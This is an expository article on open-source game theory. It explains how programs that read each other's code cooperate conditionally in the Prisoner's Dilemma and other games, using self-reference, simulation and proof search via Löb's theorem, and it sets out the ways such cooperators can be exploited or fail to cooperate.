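# Exploitability and brittleness of conditional cooperators in open-source games

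## What is an open-source game, and how can a program cooperate conditionally?

In an open-source game, also called a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. Most of the research concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Submitting programs makes cooperation possible even when the game is played only once, because a program can make its cooperation depend on the opponent's code. A program that cooperates only if the opponent passes its check is called a conditional cooperator. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have designed several since the 1980s, and the designs have turned out to be more fragile than they look.

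### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The standard payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, even though both would get 2 instead of 0 if they both cooperated. This result depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which is how Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) define the dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source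 Game Theory*.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport disputed that verdict, arguing that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found this argument unusual and replaced the players with programs to avoid questions of free will and backwards causation. Following a suggestion by K. G. Binmore, he had the players meet with their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, written on their foreheads.

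A(B) denotes the action that program A outputs after reading program B. If player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B, the outcome is (A(B), B(A)), and each player receives the corresponding payoff. The game also needs a rule for programs that never halt. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) admits only programs without loops, which always halt. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows a default action, say D, for a program that never halts.

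The argument for defection fails when players choose programs instead of actions. In the ordinary game, switching from C to D does not change the other player's action, but switching programs may change it because the opponent's program reads the new one. Tennenholtz defined a stable pair of programs, called a program equilibrium, as one in which neither player would do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

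The two simplest programs ignore their opponent's source code. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium because a player who switches programs still faces defection, against which the best possible payoff is 0. Two CooperateBots do not, because a player who switches to DefectBot raises their payoff to 3.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program X unexploitable if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. An unexploitable program never receives the −1 payoff. This property is worth having, but even DefectBot has it, so players want an unexploitable program that also cooperates with a decent range of opponents, including itself.

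If X is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, then both players submitting X is an equilibrium. An opponent can earn 3 only by defecting while X cooperates, which never happens because X is unexploitable. Every other outcome gives the opponent at most 2, which they already get by submitting X.

### Comparing the text

The crudest check is to look at whether the opponent is the same program, character for character.

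```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source code = CliqueBot's source code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program against it faces defection and earns 0 at best. R. Preston McAfee described this program in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard found it independently, learning of McAfee's article as his own was about to go to print, and Tennenholtz recast it as a program equilibrium. The name CliqueBot comes from Barasz and colleagues.

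A program can compare another program's source code with its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on. Howard's method, which works in plain English as well as in BASIC, uses a text made up of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Following the instructions, the reader checks whether a candidate text consists of the quoted passage followed by the quoted passage in quotation marks. Only a text identical to the original passes. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own source code a quine, and a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that any program can refer to its own code in this way. Every conditional cooperator below relies on this kind of self-reference.

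Howard imagined a tournament in which five unconditional defectors and five self-recognising programs all play each other once. With the standard payoffs, each defector scores 0, while each self-recogniser scores 8 by cooperating with its four copies. (Howard's own matrix paid 1 for mutual defection, so the scores were 9 and 13.) Tennenholtz extended the approach from the Prisoner's Dilemma to any game. Programs that compare text and punish whoever deviates can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

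CliqueBot cooperates with too few programs. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line creates a new type of program, and that the two types then always defect against each other.

### Running the opponent

A player cares about what an opponent does rather than how its code is written, so it seems natural to run the opponent's program and observe its move.

```
Simulator(opponent):
    return opponent(Simulator)
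```

Against CooperateBot the simulation returns C and the program cooperates. Against DefectBot it returns D and the program defects. Now let two of these programs, S₁ and S₂, meet:

1. To choose an action, S₁ runs S₂ with S₁ as its opponent.
2. The only instruction in S₂ is to run its opponent, so the simulated S₂ starts a simulation of S₁.
3. The simulated S₁ starts a simulation of S₂, as in step 1.

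Each simulation waits for the result of the one below it, and there is no lowest level, because every copy starts another simulation before it returns an action. Neither program halts, so they never cooperate, even though each is written to cooperate if the other does.

A time limit stops the regress but doesn't produce cooperation. Howard considers programs that simulate the opponent for N steps and defect if it hasn't finished by then. Suppose two copies with the same N meet, and each finishes after t steps, where t is at most N. Each would have to simulate all t steps of the other's run, and also start the simulation and return the result, which takes more than t steps. This is a contradiction, so neither copy finishes within N steps, and both defect. Oesterheld (2018) found a better solution in *Robust program equilibrium*, the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small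 probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

### Proving something about the opponent

Mathematicians often establish what a computation will do without carrying it out. A program can try the same thing on its opponent.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

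Peano Arithmetic (PA) consists of axioms about the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and mathematical induction, together with the ordinary rules of logic. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and a computer can check it. Numbers can encode a program and the complete record of its run, so "This program returns C" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

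Numbers can also encode proofs, so some statements of arithmetic are about what PA proves. The symbol □φ stands for the statement "φ has a proof in PA". Most mistakes in this subject come from treating □φ and φ as interchangeable. FairBot's safety rests on the assumption, made from outside PA, that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable.

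FairBot as defined is an idealisation, because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found nothing. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic instead of running code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that a computer could run, DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only proofs of up to k symbols. They also study its mirror image, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

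FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because a short proof shows that CooperateBot returns C on every input. It defects against DefectBot because a sound system can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. However, PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To do so, it would have to prove that it has no proof of that false statement, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that PA can't do this if it is consistent. The stronger system PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

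### Löb's theorem

The match that matters most is FairBot against another FairBot, and here it looks as though the regress should return. Each program cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, which depends on whether there is a proof that the first does. A theorem of the logician M. H. Löb settles the matter:

**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

The arrow means "if … then", so the hypothesis is that PA proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Although this only means that PA is reliable about φ, Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove it only if PA also proves φ. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and would therefore be inconsistent.

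The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence, built with the same kind of trick as the self-quoting program. Let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ", in symbols ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has a proof too, by the equivalence. □ψ also has a proof, because checking a particular proof is a finite computation, which PA can reproduce line by line. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. By the theorem's hypothesis, PA also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA therefore proves □ψ, which together with □ψ → φ gives φ.

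The online post *AI cooperation in practice* applies Löb's theorem to a program that searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. The program returns 1, although both outputs look consistent with this rule. To see why, let φ be "this program returns 1". Ignoring the length limit, PA proves □φ → φ, because the program returns 1 if a proof of φ exists. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the program finds a proof.

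### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot against an exact copy of itself is nearly the same puzzle, and Barasz and colleagues solve it in two lines. They then give a more informative second proof, which does not rely on the programs being identical. In it, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ are separately written programs. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The symbol ∧ means "and". PA proves each of the following lines.

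1. **□A → B, and □B → A.** This comes from reading the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and its opponent's cooperation is statement A. The other half is the same with the programs exchanged.
2. **(□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).** This puts the two halves of line 1 together. If A and B both have proofs, then both programs cooperate.
3. **□(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).** A proof of "A and B" turns into a proof of A with one more step that drops B, and likewise into a proof of B.
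4. **□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).** Line 3 leads from the left side to □A ∧ □B, and line 2 leads from there to A ∧ B.
5. **A ∧ B.** Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with A ∧ B in the place of φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

PA therefore proves A, which FairBot₂ looks for, and B, which FairBot₁ looks for, so both searches succeed and the outcome is (C, C). Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues include his proof in their paper. Since FairBot is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, two FairBots also form a program equilibrium.

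If neither program found a proof, both would defect, and neither would have made a mistake. The argument nevertheless leads to mutual cooperation because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation, which is the link that Löb's theorem needs. The code has no corresponding rule for a proof of defection, since FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails.

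None of the five lines mentions the wording of either program, either. Extra spaces, new variable names or a different programming language make no difference so long as PA proves line 1. This is a large improvement on CliqueBot, but FairBot still does badly in places. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
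|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Conditional cooperators have four known faults, two of which appear here. One is that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway, and so earns 2 where DefectBot and CliqueBot earn 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious waste, and their PrudentBot adds a second condition to prevent it. The other is that CliqueBot and FairBot earn nothing from each other, although each cooperates with a copy of itself. The same failure can occur between programs that behave identically and differ only in their source code.

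A program that sometimes cooperates without waiting for the result of its check can also be exploited, because an opponent can defect against it. A program that waits for a proof is safe only if its proof system is sound. The remaining fault, the spurious proof, affects agents that reason about their own output. In logic, "if I cooperate, I get −1" is true whenever the agent does not cooperate. An agent can therefore find a valid proof of that sentence, defect because of it, and by defecting make the sentence true.

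## How can a cooperator that simulates its opponent be exploited?

A program can simulate its opponent without analysing how it works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, favour simulation partly for this reason, since it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run it. Two simulators would simulate each other forever unless one stopped and acted without a result, and a program that does this may cooperate with a defector. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot is designed to take this risk rarely and at random. Its losses are tiny under the conditions he assumes, but can be total if one of those conditions fails.

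### A coin toss that ends the regress

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

If two copies, F₁ and F₂, meet with ε = 0.05, the random step is like tossing a coin that lands heads one time in twenty.

1. F₁ tosses its coin. On heads it returns C and stops.
2. On tails, F₁ runs F₂ with F₁ as the opponent. This simulated F₂ tosses a coin of its own and returns C on heads.
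3. On tails, the simulated F₂ runs F₁, which tosses again, and so on down.
4. Eventually a coin lands heads and that run returns C. The run above it copies the C, the next one copies that, and the C travels up to F₁.

Meanwhile, F₂ runs its own chain. The outcome is always (C, C), because C is the only action that appears in either chain.

The chance that n tosses in a row all land tails is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. On average F₁ sets off (1 − ε)/ε simulated runs, which makes 1/ε runs counting F₁ itself. When ε = 0.05, these averages are 19 and 20, and only about 0.6% of chains get past 100 tosses. Only one of the two programs needs to toss a coin for both to halt with probability 1. Oesterheld (2022) allows the players to choose different probabilities, and one of these may be 0, which turns that player's program into the plain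 simulator that could never finish against its own copy.

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggested to Oesterheld that the programs' repeated calls to each other are wasteful, and more so as ε gets smaller. Oesterheld agreed, but thought a good compiler could avoid most of them. When two of these programs meet, the compiler could work out that a C will appear at some depth and that every level above will copy it, and so return C without running the chain.

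### What a defector can earn

Under the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. A player's expected payoff is therefore three times the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that the player's own program cooperates.

Suppose an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability q, independently in each run, whether the run is simulated or real. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if its coin lands heads, or if the coin lands tails and the simulated opponent returns C. The probability of that is ε + (1 − ε)q. So the opponent earns

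3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

As long as ε is below 2/3, the bracket 2 − 3ε is positive and the opponent earns more the more often it cooperates. The best it can do is to cooperate always, which earns exactly 2. That is why two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. (At ε = 2/3 the opponent earns 2 whatever it does, so the equilibrium just survives.)

DefectBot has q = 0 and earns 3ε, which is 0.15 when ε = 0.05, while ε-grounded FairBot loses ε, or 0.05. One game in twenty ends in (C, D), so ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable in the strict sense. But its expected payoff is q(2 + ε) − ε, which is at least −ε for every q. The exploiting opponent also earns 0.15 instead of the 2 points it would get by cooperating, so a player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to exploit it.

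Making ε smaller reduces the loss and lengthens the chain in the same proportion:

| ε | Average runs in a chain against a copy | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses only the first round. In the program, the coin landing heads corresponds to the first round, and simulating the opponent corresponds to looking back at its previous move. Oesterheld turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties, including exploitability, which he described to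 Filan as how much more the opponent can earn than the player. For ε-grounded FairBot with the standard payoffs, this gap is 4ε(1 − q), which is at most 0.2 when ε = 0.05.

### Telling a simulation from the real game

The formula assumes that the opponent cooperates with the same probability q in the simulation and in the real game. Suppose instead that it cooperates with probability s when simulated and r when the game is real. Its expected payoff is then 3[ε + (1 − ε)s] − r. With s = 1 and r = 0, the opponent earns 3 whatever the value of ε. The simulated opponent always cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates too and gets −1 in every game.

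In the formal game, a program can't tell whether it is being simulated. Its only inputs are the other program's source code and some random numbers, and it gets the same kind of input in a simulation as when it is run for real. Cooper and colleagues compare it to a player in a repeated game that ends with a fixed probability after each round, who never knows which round is the last. On an actual computer, a program may also be able to read the clock, the memory in use or the number of unfinished calls above its own, and any of these could reveal that it is being simulated.

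The detection doesn't have to be very accurate, either. Suppose the opponent guesses which kind of run it is in, cooperates if it guesses "simulation" and defects if it guesses "real", and is right with probability a in both cases. It earns 3ε − 1 + a(4 − 3ε), which for ε = 0.05 is 3.85a − 0.85. This exceeds 2, the payoff from honest cooperation, once a is above about 0.74. Shrinking ε barely helps, because the threshold never rises above 0.75.

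An opponent can also exploit ε-grounded FairBot by reading its coin. The bound assumes that the opponent's choice does not depend on that coin. If both programs read the same public coin toss, and simulated runs read it as well, an opponent can defect on heads and cooperate on tails. On heads, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without simulating, so the opponent gets 3. On tails, the simulated opponent also reads tails and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and both players get 2. The opponent averages 2 + ε, which is 2.05 when ε = 0.05, and ε-grounded FairBot averages 1.85. The opponent's gain is small, but it destroys the equilibrium for every positive ε.

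A predictable random number generator is worse. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. Suppose every program in a match starts from the same known seed, and a simulated program continues from its simulator's place in the sequence. The opponent then draws the first number in a real run but a later one in a simulation, because ε-grounded FairBot has already used the first for its coin flip. An opponent that checks which number it has drawn can recognise the simulation and earn the full 3.

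### Running out of time

The bound also assumes that every run finishes, so in practice the game needs a rule for runs that don't. Defaulting to D is the safe choice. An opponent that loops forever then counts as a defector. ε-grounded FairBot gets stuck simulating it and also defaults to D, unless its coin lands heads, so the payoffs are the same as against DefectBot.

If programs that run out of time cooperate by default, an opponent could exploit ε-grounded FairBot. When both programs have the same time limit, the opponent can idle until just before the limit and then return D. ε-grounded FairBot has to simulate all of that idling and also run its own instructions, so it exceeds the limit and cooperates by default. The opponent earns 3 without needing to detect anything.

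When the default is D, time limits lead to missed cooperation instead. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, or defects if the simulation doesn't finish. Both BudgetBot and ε-grounded FairBot return C whenever their simulations do, but the chain of calls between them may take more than a second. If there is time for 20 tosses, BudgetBot defects whenever all 20 land tails, which happens 36% of the time when ε = 0.05. BudgetBot can also time out when ε-grounded FairBot simulates it, and each player gets about 1.3 on average instead of 2.

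A comment under the post proposes an allowance of computing steps, from which each program gives a share to any program it simulates. Every chain of simulations would then end within a fixed number of steps. But if programs can read their remaining allowance, the opponent can again detect when it is being simulated, because it starts with less than the full amount.

Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt. For their most general results, they also exclude programs that punish a wrong action by looping forever.

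### Simulating the opponent against a third program

There is a cheaper way to avoid the regress, with no coin and no long chains: run the opponent against some simple program instead of against oneself. Duclaux and colleagues include such a program in their library under the name TitForTatBot, although ε-grounded FairBot is closer to the strategy of that name. It meets its match in another program from the same library, OBot. Their definitions amount to this:

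```
TitForTatBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CooperateBot)

OBot(opponent):
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = C and opponent(DefectBot) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

TitForTatBot's move against OBot comes out as follows.

1. TitForTatBot runs OBot against CooperateBot.
2. OBot runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot and gets C, then runs CooperateBot against DefectBot and gets C again.
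3. Both tests have succeeded, so OBot returns C, and TitForTatBot copies it.

OBot's move against TitForTatBot is different.

1. OBot runs TitForTatBot against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot, gets C, and returns C.
2. OBot runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot. TitForTatBot runs DefectBot against CooperateBot, gets D, and returns D.
3. One test has failed, so OBot returns D.

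The outcome is (C, D), with −1 for TitForTatBot and 3 for OBot. Nothing here is random, so it happens every time.

TitForTatBot accurately simulated OBot cooperating with CooperateBot, but that simulation doesn't show how OBot plays against TitForTatBot. OBot treats the two differently because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, which protects it from DefectBot but makes OBot defect on it. ε-grounded FairBot does much better here because it simulates the match it is playing. It cooperates with DefectBot only when its coin lands heads, so OBot cooperates with it with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, OBot earns about 0.24 from the encounter and ε-grounded FairBot about 0.05.

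The mistake can also go the other way. DBot, from the same library, runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. It defects on CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects on DBot. But DBot cooperates with TitForTatBot, so the outcome is (D, C), and TitForTatBot accidentally gains a point over mutual cooperation.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers the same test as a way to avoid nested simulations. The proposed program cooperates with "nice" programs, those that don't try to exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate, and identifies them by how they treat CooperateBot. The post then gives an exploiter that passes the test and still defects in the game. It runs its opponent with an empty value in place of a program. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the exploiter also plays C. A program that tries to run its opponent crashes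 on the empty value, and the exploiter then plays D. The post argues that patching this trick wouldn't achieve much, because the opponent can read the code it is facing and can always distinguish a naive program from the real player.

The post's next attempt edits the opponent's code before examining it. The edit makes every simulation in that code return C, and the test checks whether the edited program can still defect. A program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with DefectBot passes this test, because the edit supplies the C that it would almost never get in a real match. Restricting the edit to simulations of the current match fixes this, but then two copies of the tester defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation for the edit to change.

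### When one simulation is not enough

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, chance differences between the opponent's simulated and real actions don't affect ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff. Each action adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the average depends only on how often each action is played. For example, if the opponent tosses a fair coin in every run and ε = 0.05, about 26% of games end in (C, D) and about 24% in (D, C), and ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.975.

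In other games, a program that simulates its opponent is easier to exploit. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the result is "fair". If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, it receives the money with probability 1 − q, and then keeps $6 if it is greedy or $2 if it is fair. Its expected payoff in dollars is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). Always being fair earns $2, but being greedy a quarter of the time earns $2.25 on average. This works because the program randomizes separately in the simulation and in the real game, so it can be fair in the first and greedy in the second.

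Player 1 can make occasional greed unprofitable by simulating player 2 twice and sending only if both runs are fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, its expected payoff is then 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is never more than the 2 it gets by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues use this program to support an equilibrium in which player 1 sends and player 2 is fair. They also prove that ε-grounded programs cannot support this equilibrium when each program has only its own random numbers.

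The repair works because player 2's program simulates nobody. If every program started two simulations, as in a three-player game where each program simulates both of the others, each level would contain on average 2(1 − ε) times as many runs as the one above. For ε below one half, the runs would multiply faster than the coin tosses could end them, and Cooper and colleagues show that the process would halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, that is about 5%.

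Simulating just one of the other players, picked at random, is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. It works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma for ε up to 1/3, because a program can punish by defecting, which hurts everyone, including the culprit. It fails in a game where player 1 can only punish by taking points from one player and giving them to another. If player 1's simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 2 may be the culprit or may be punishing a defection by player 3 further down the chain of simulations, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

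Cooper and colleagues avoid the explosion by making all the simulations stop together. Their programs share an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program works as follows.

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one smaller than ε. Call the count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same list with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program therefore finds a smaller T than the program that called it.
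4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game with T past rounds, and chooses its action accordingly.

Every branch stops at the same number on the list, so the process halts with probability 1. Its average running time may still be infinite, because the number of runs grows exponentially with T. Most of these runs are duplicates, so a program that stores its results has a finite average running time, which grows polynomially as ε shrinks.

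Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs, given the shared list, can sustain all the payoffs Tennenholtz achieved by comparing text in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The programs also treat opponents that behave identically the same way, even if their code differs.

The shared list is a strong requirement. Filan finds private randomness more realistic: a player may be able to sample from what the opponent might do without learning what it will do this time. If each program has only its own random numbers, some outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14 and leaves them nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 regardless of what the third does, but a single lawyer can do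 nothing against a defector. (When several pirates defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.)

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two can detect this at most 3/4 of the time, and without shared randomness they detect it independently. If each hires a lawyer on detecting it, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish him by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66, which is still more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. With shared randomness, the other two would detect his defections on the same occasions and hire their lawyers together, which would limit him to 9.

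A cleverer simulator does not solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the others only by running them. They define a program's depth as the number of levels of simulation beneath it, which varies with its random numbers. If a pirate defects only at depth t or more, the others can detect this only at depth t + 1 or more. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose he defects whenever he reaches it. To deter him, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1 onwards, and to deter pirate 2, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. That contradicts the choice of t, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for any such programs.

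The difficulty disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough in these games to sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, provided that each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For games in general, they leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness.

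## Is a cooperator that demands proof safe from exploitation?

ε-grounded FairBot can lose because it sometimes cooperates without knowing what its opponent will do. FairBot and its bounded version, DUPOC(k), never take that risk. They cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates with them, so if everything they prove is true, no opponent can defect on them. This protection depends on the proof system, on the software that checks the proofs, and on the source code that the opponent hands over. It also depends on which sentence the program proves, and a program that proves a slightly different one can lose every time.

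### What the guarantee rests on

The soundness argument for FairBot carries over to DUPOC(k), because a sound system has no proof of a false sentence, whatever the proof's length. DUPOC(k) is therefore unexploitable at every k, including a k so small that it never finds a proof and plays like DefectBot. It is also safe against OBot, the program that exploits TitForTatBot in every game. OBot defects against any program that defects against DefectBot, as DUPOC(k) does, so the sentence "OBot cooperates with DUPOC(k)" is false and has no proof, and both programs defect.

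The argument needs a sound proof system, and a system can be consistent without being sound. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom that PA is inconsistent, even though that axiom is false. Barasz and colleagues remark that a FairBot using this extended system would still cooperate with one using PA+1. But AbsurdBot, a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, would exploit this FairBot. AbsurdBot always defects, because PA doesn't prove 0 = 1. The added axiom, however, implies that PA does prove it, so the extended system proves that AbsurdBot cooperates. The FairBot finds this proof, cooperates and gets −1.

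AbsurdBot, like FairBot, is an idealisation with an unlimited search. Against programs that run and halt, DUPOC(k) is safe from exploitation as long as its proof system is consistent. If such a program reads DUPOC(k) and returns D, PA can prove that it returned D by reproducing the run line by line. A system that includes PA and also proved that the program returned C would be inconsistent.

The proof checker also has to be correct. Critch and colleagues assume that it works, and it is the one function they don't write out in their paper. DUPOC(k) tries every string of up to k characters, so it will cooperate with a defector if the checker wrongly accepts even one of them as proof that the defector will cooperate. Raising k gives it more strings to try, and so more chances of hitting such an error.

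Finally, the code that DUPOC(k) reads must be the code that its opponent runs. A player who hands over CooperateBot's code but runs DefectBot earns 3, because DUPOC(k) validly proves that CooperateBot cooperates, and so cooperates with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their set-up.

An opponent that randomises doesn't cooperate for certain, so it needs a different test. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large proof budgets, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random numbers are independent. With q = 0.9 and independent random numbers, 9% of games between two copies end in (C, D), so this version is exploitable in the strict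 sense.

On average it is still safe. Under the standard payoffs, a player's expected payoff is three times the other's probability of cooperating, minus their own. If the program finds its proof, its expected payoff is therefore at least 3q − q = 2q, or 1.8 when q = 0.9. Without a proof, it defects and can't get less than 0. An opponent gains nothing by cheating, since the best it can do is cooperate with probability exactly q, which also earns 2q.

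### Why PA can't certify FairBot

Peano Arithmetic (PA) can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable. If it could, it could also prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and therefore prove its own consistency.

PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot but can't prove that it defects against AbsurdBot. PA+1 does prove that AbsurdBot defects, so FairBot must also defect to avoid exploitation. FairBot cooperates with AbsurdBot only if PA proves that AbsurdBot cooperates. PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which would make PA+1 inconsistent. PA+1 would therefore have to prove its own consistency to show that FairBot defects, and Gödel's theorem also rules this out. PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, proves that FairBot defects against AbsurdBot, but it fails in the same way on a program that cooperates only if PA+1 proves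 0 = 1. No system in this series proves that FairBot is safe from every opponent.

The soundness argument is still correct. It assumes that everything PA proves is true, which PA can't prove about itself.

The difficulty is milder for DUPOC(k). Only finitely many sentences have proofs of at most k symbols, and PA can list them and prove each one. So for any particular k, PA can prove that DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, though the proof may be far longer than k symbols.

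### Giving the benefit of the doubt

CUPOD(k) has the opposite default.

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent(CUPOD(k)) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Soundness now protects the opponent, because CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that the opponent defects. The outcome is therefore never (D, C), so CUPOD(k) never exploits anyone. But it can be exploited, because it cooperates with every defector whose defection it fails to prove.

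Critch and colleagues illustrate this with DefectBot. No proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) finds none and cooperates, and the outcome is (C, D). With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD has ample room for a proof, which they think a hardworking undergraduate could write out by hand. It finds one and defects, so the outcome is (D, D).

An opponent who has read CUPOD's source code and knows k can exploit it even when its budget is large. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence has to name the opponent's program. A player can pad DefectBot with useless code until its name is longer than k symbols. CUPOD(k) then cannot prove that the padded program defects, so it cooperates and gets −1.

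Padding has the reverse effect on a program that faces DUPOC(k). If CooperateBot is too long for DUPOC(k) to prove anything about it, DUPOC(k) defects and the outcome is (D, C). Critch and colleagues consider this a merit of DUPOC because rewarding only cooperation that other programs can verify gives players a reason to write readable code.

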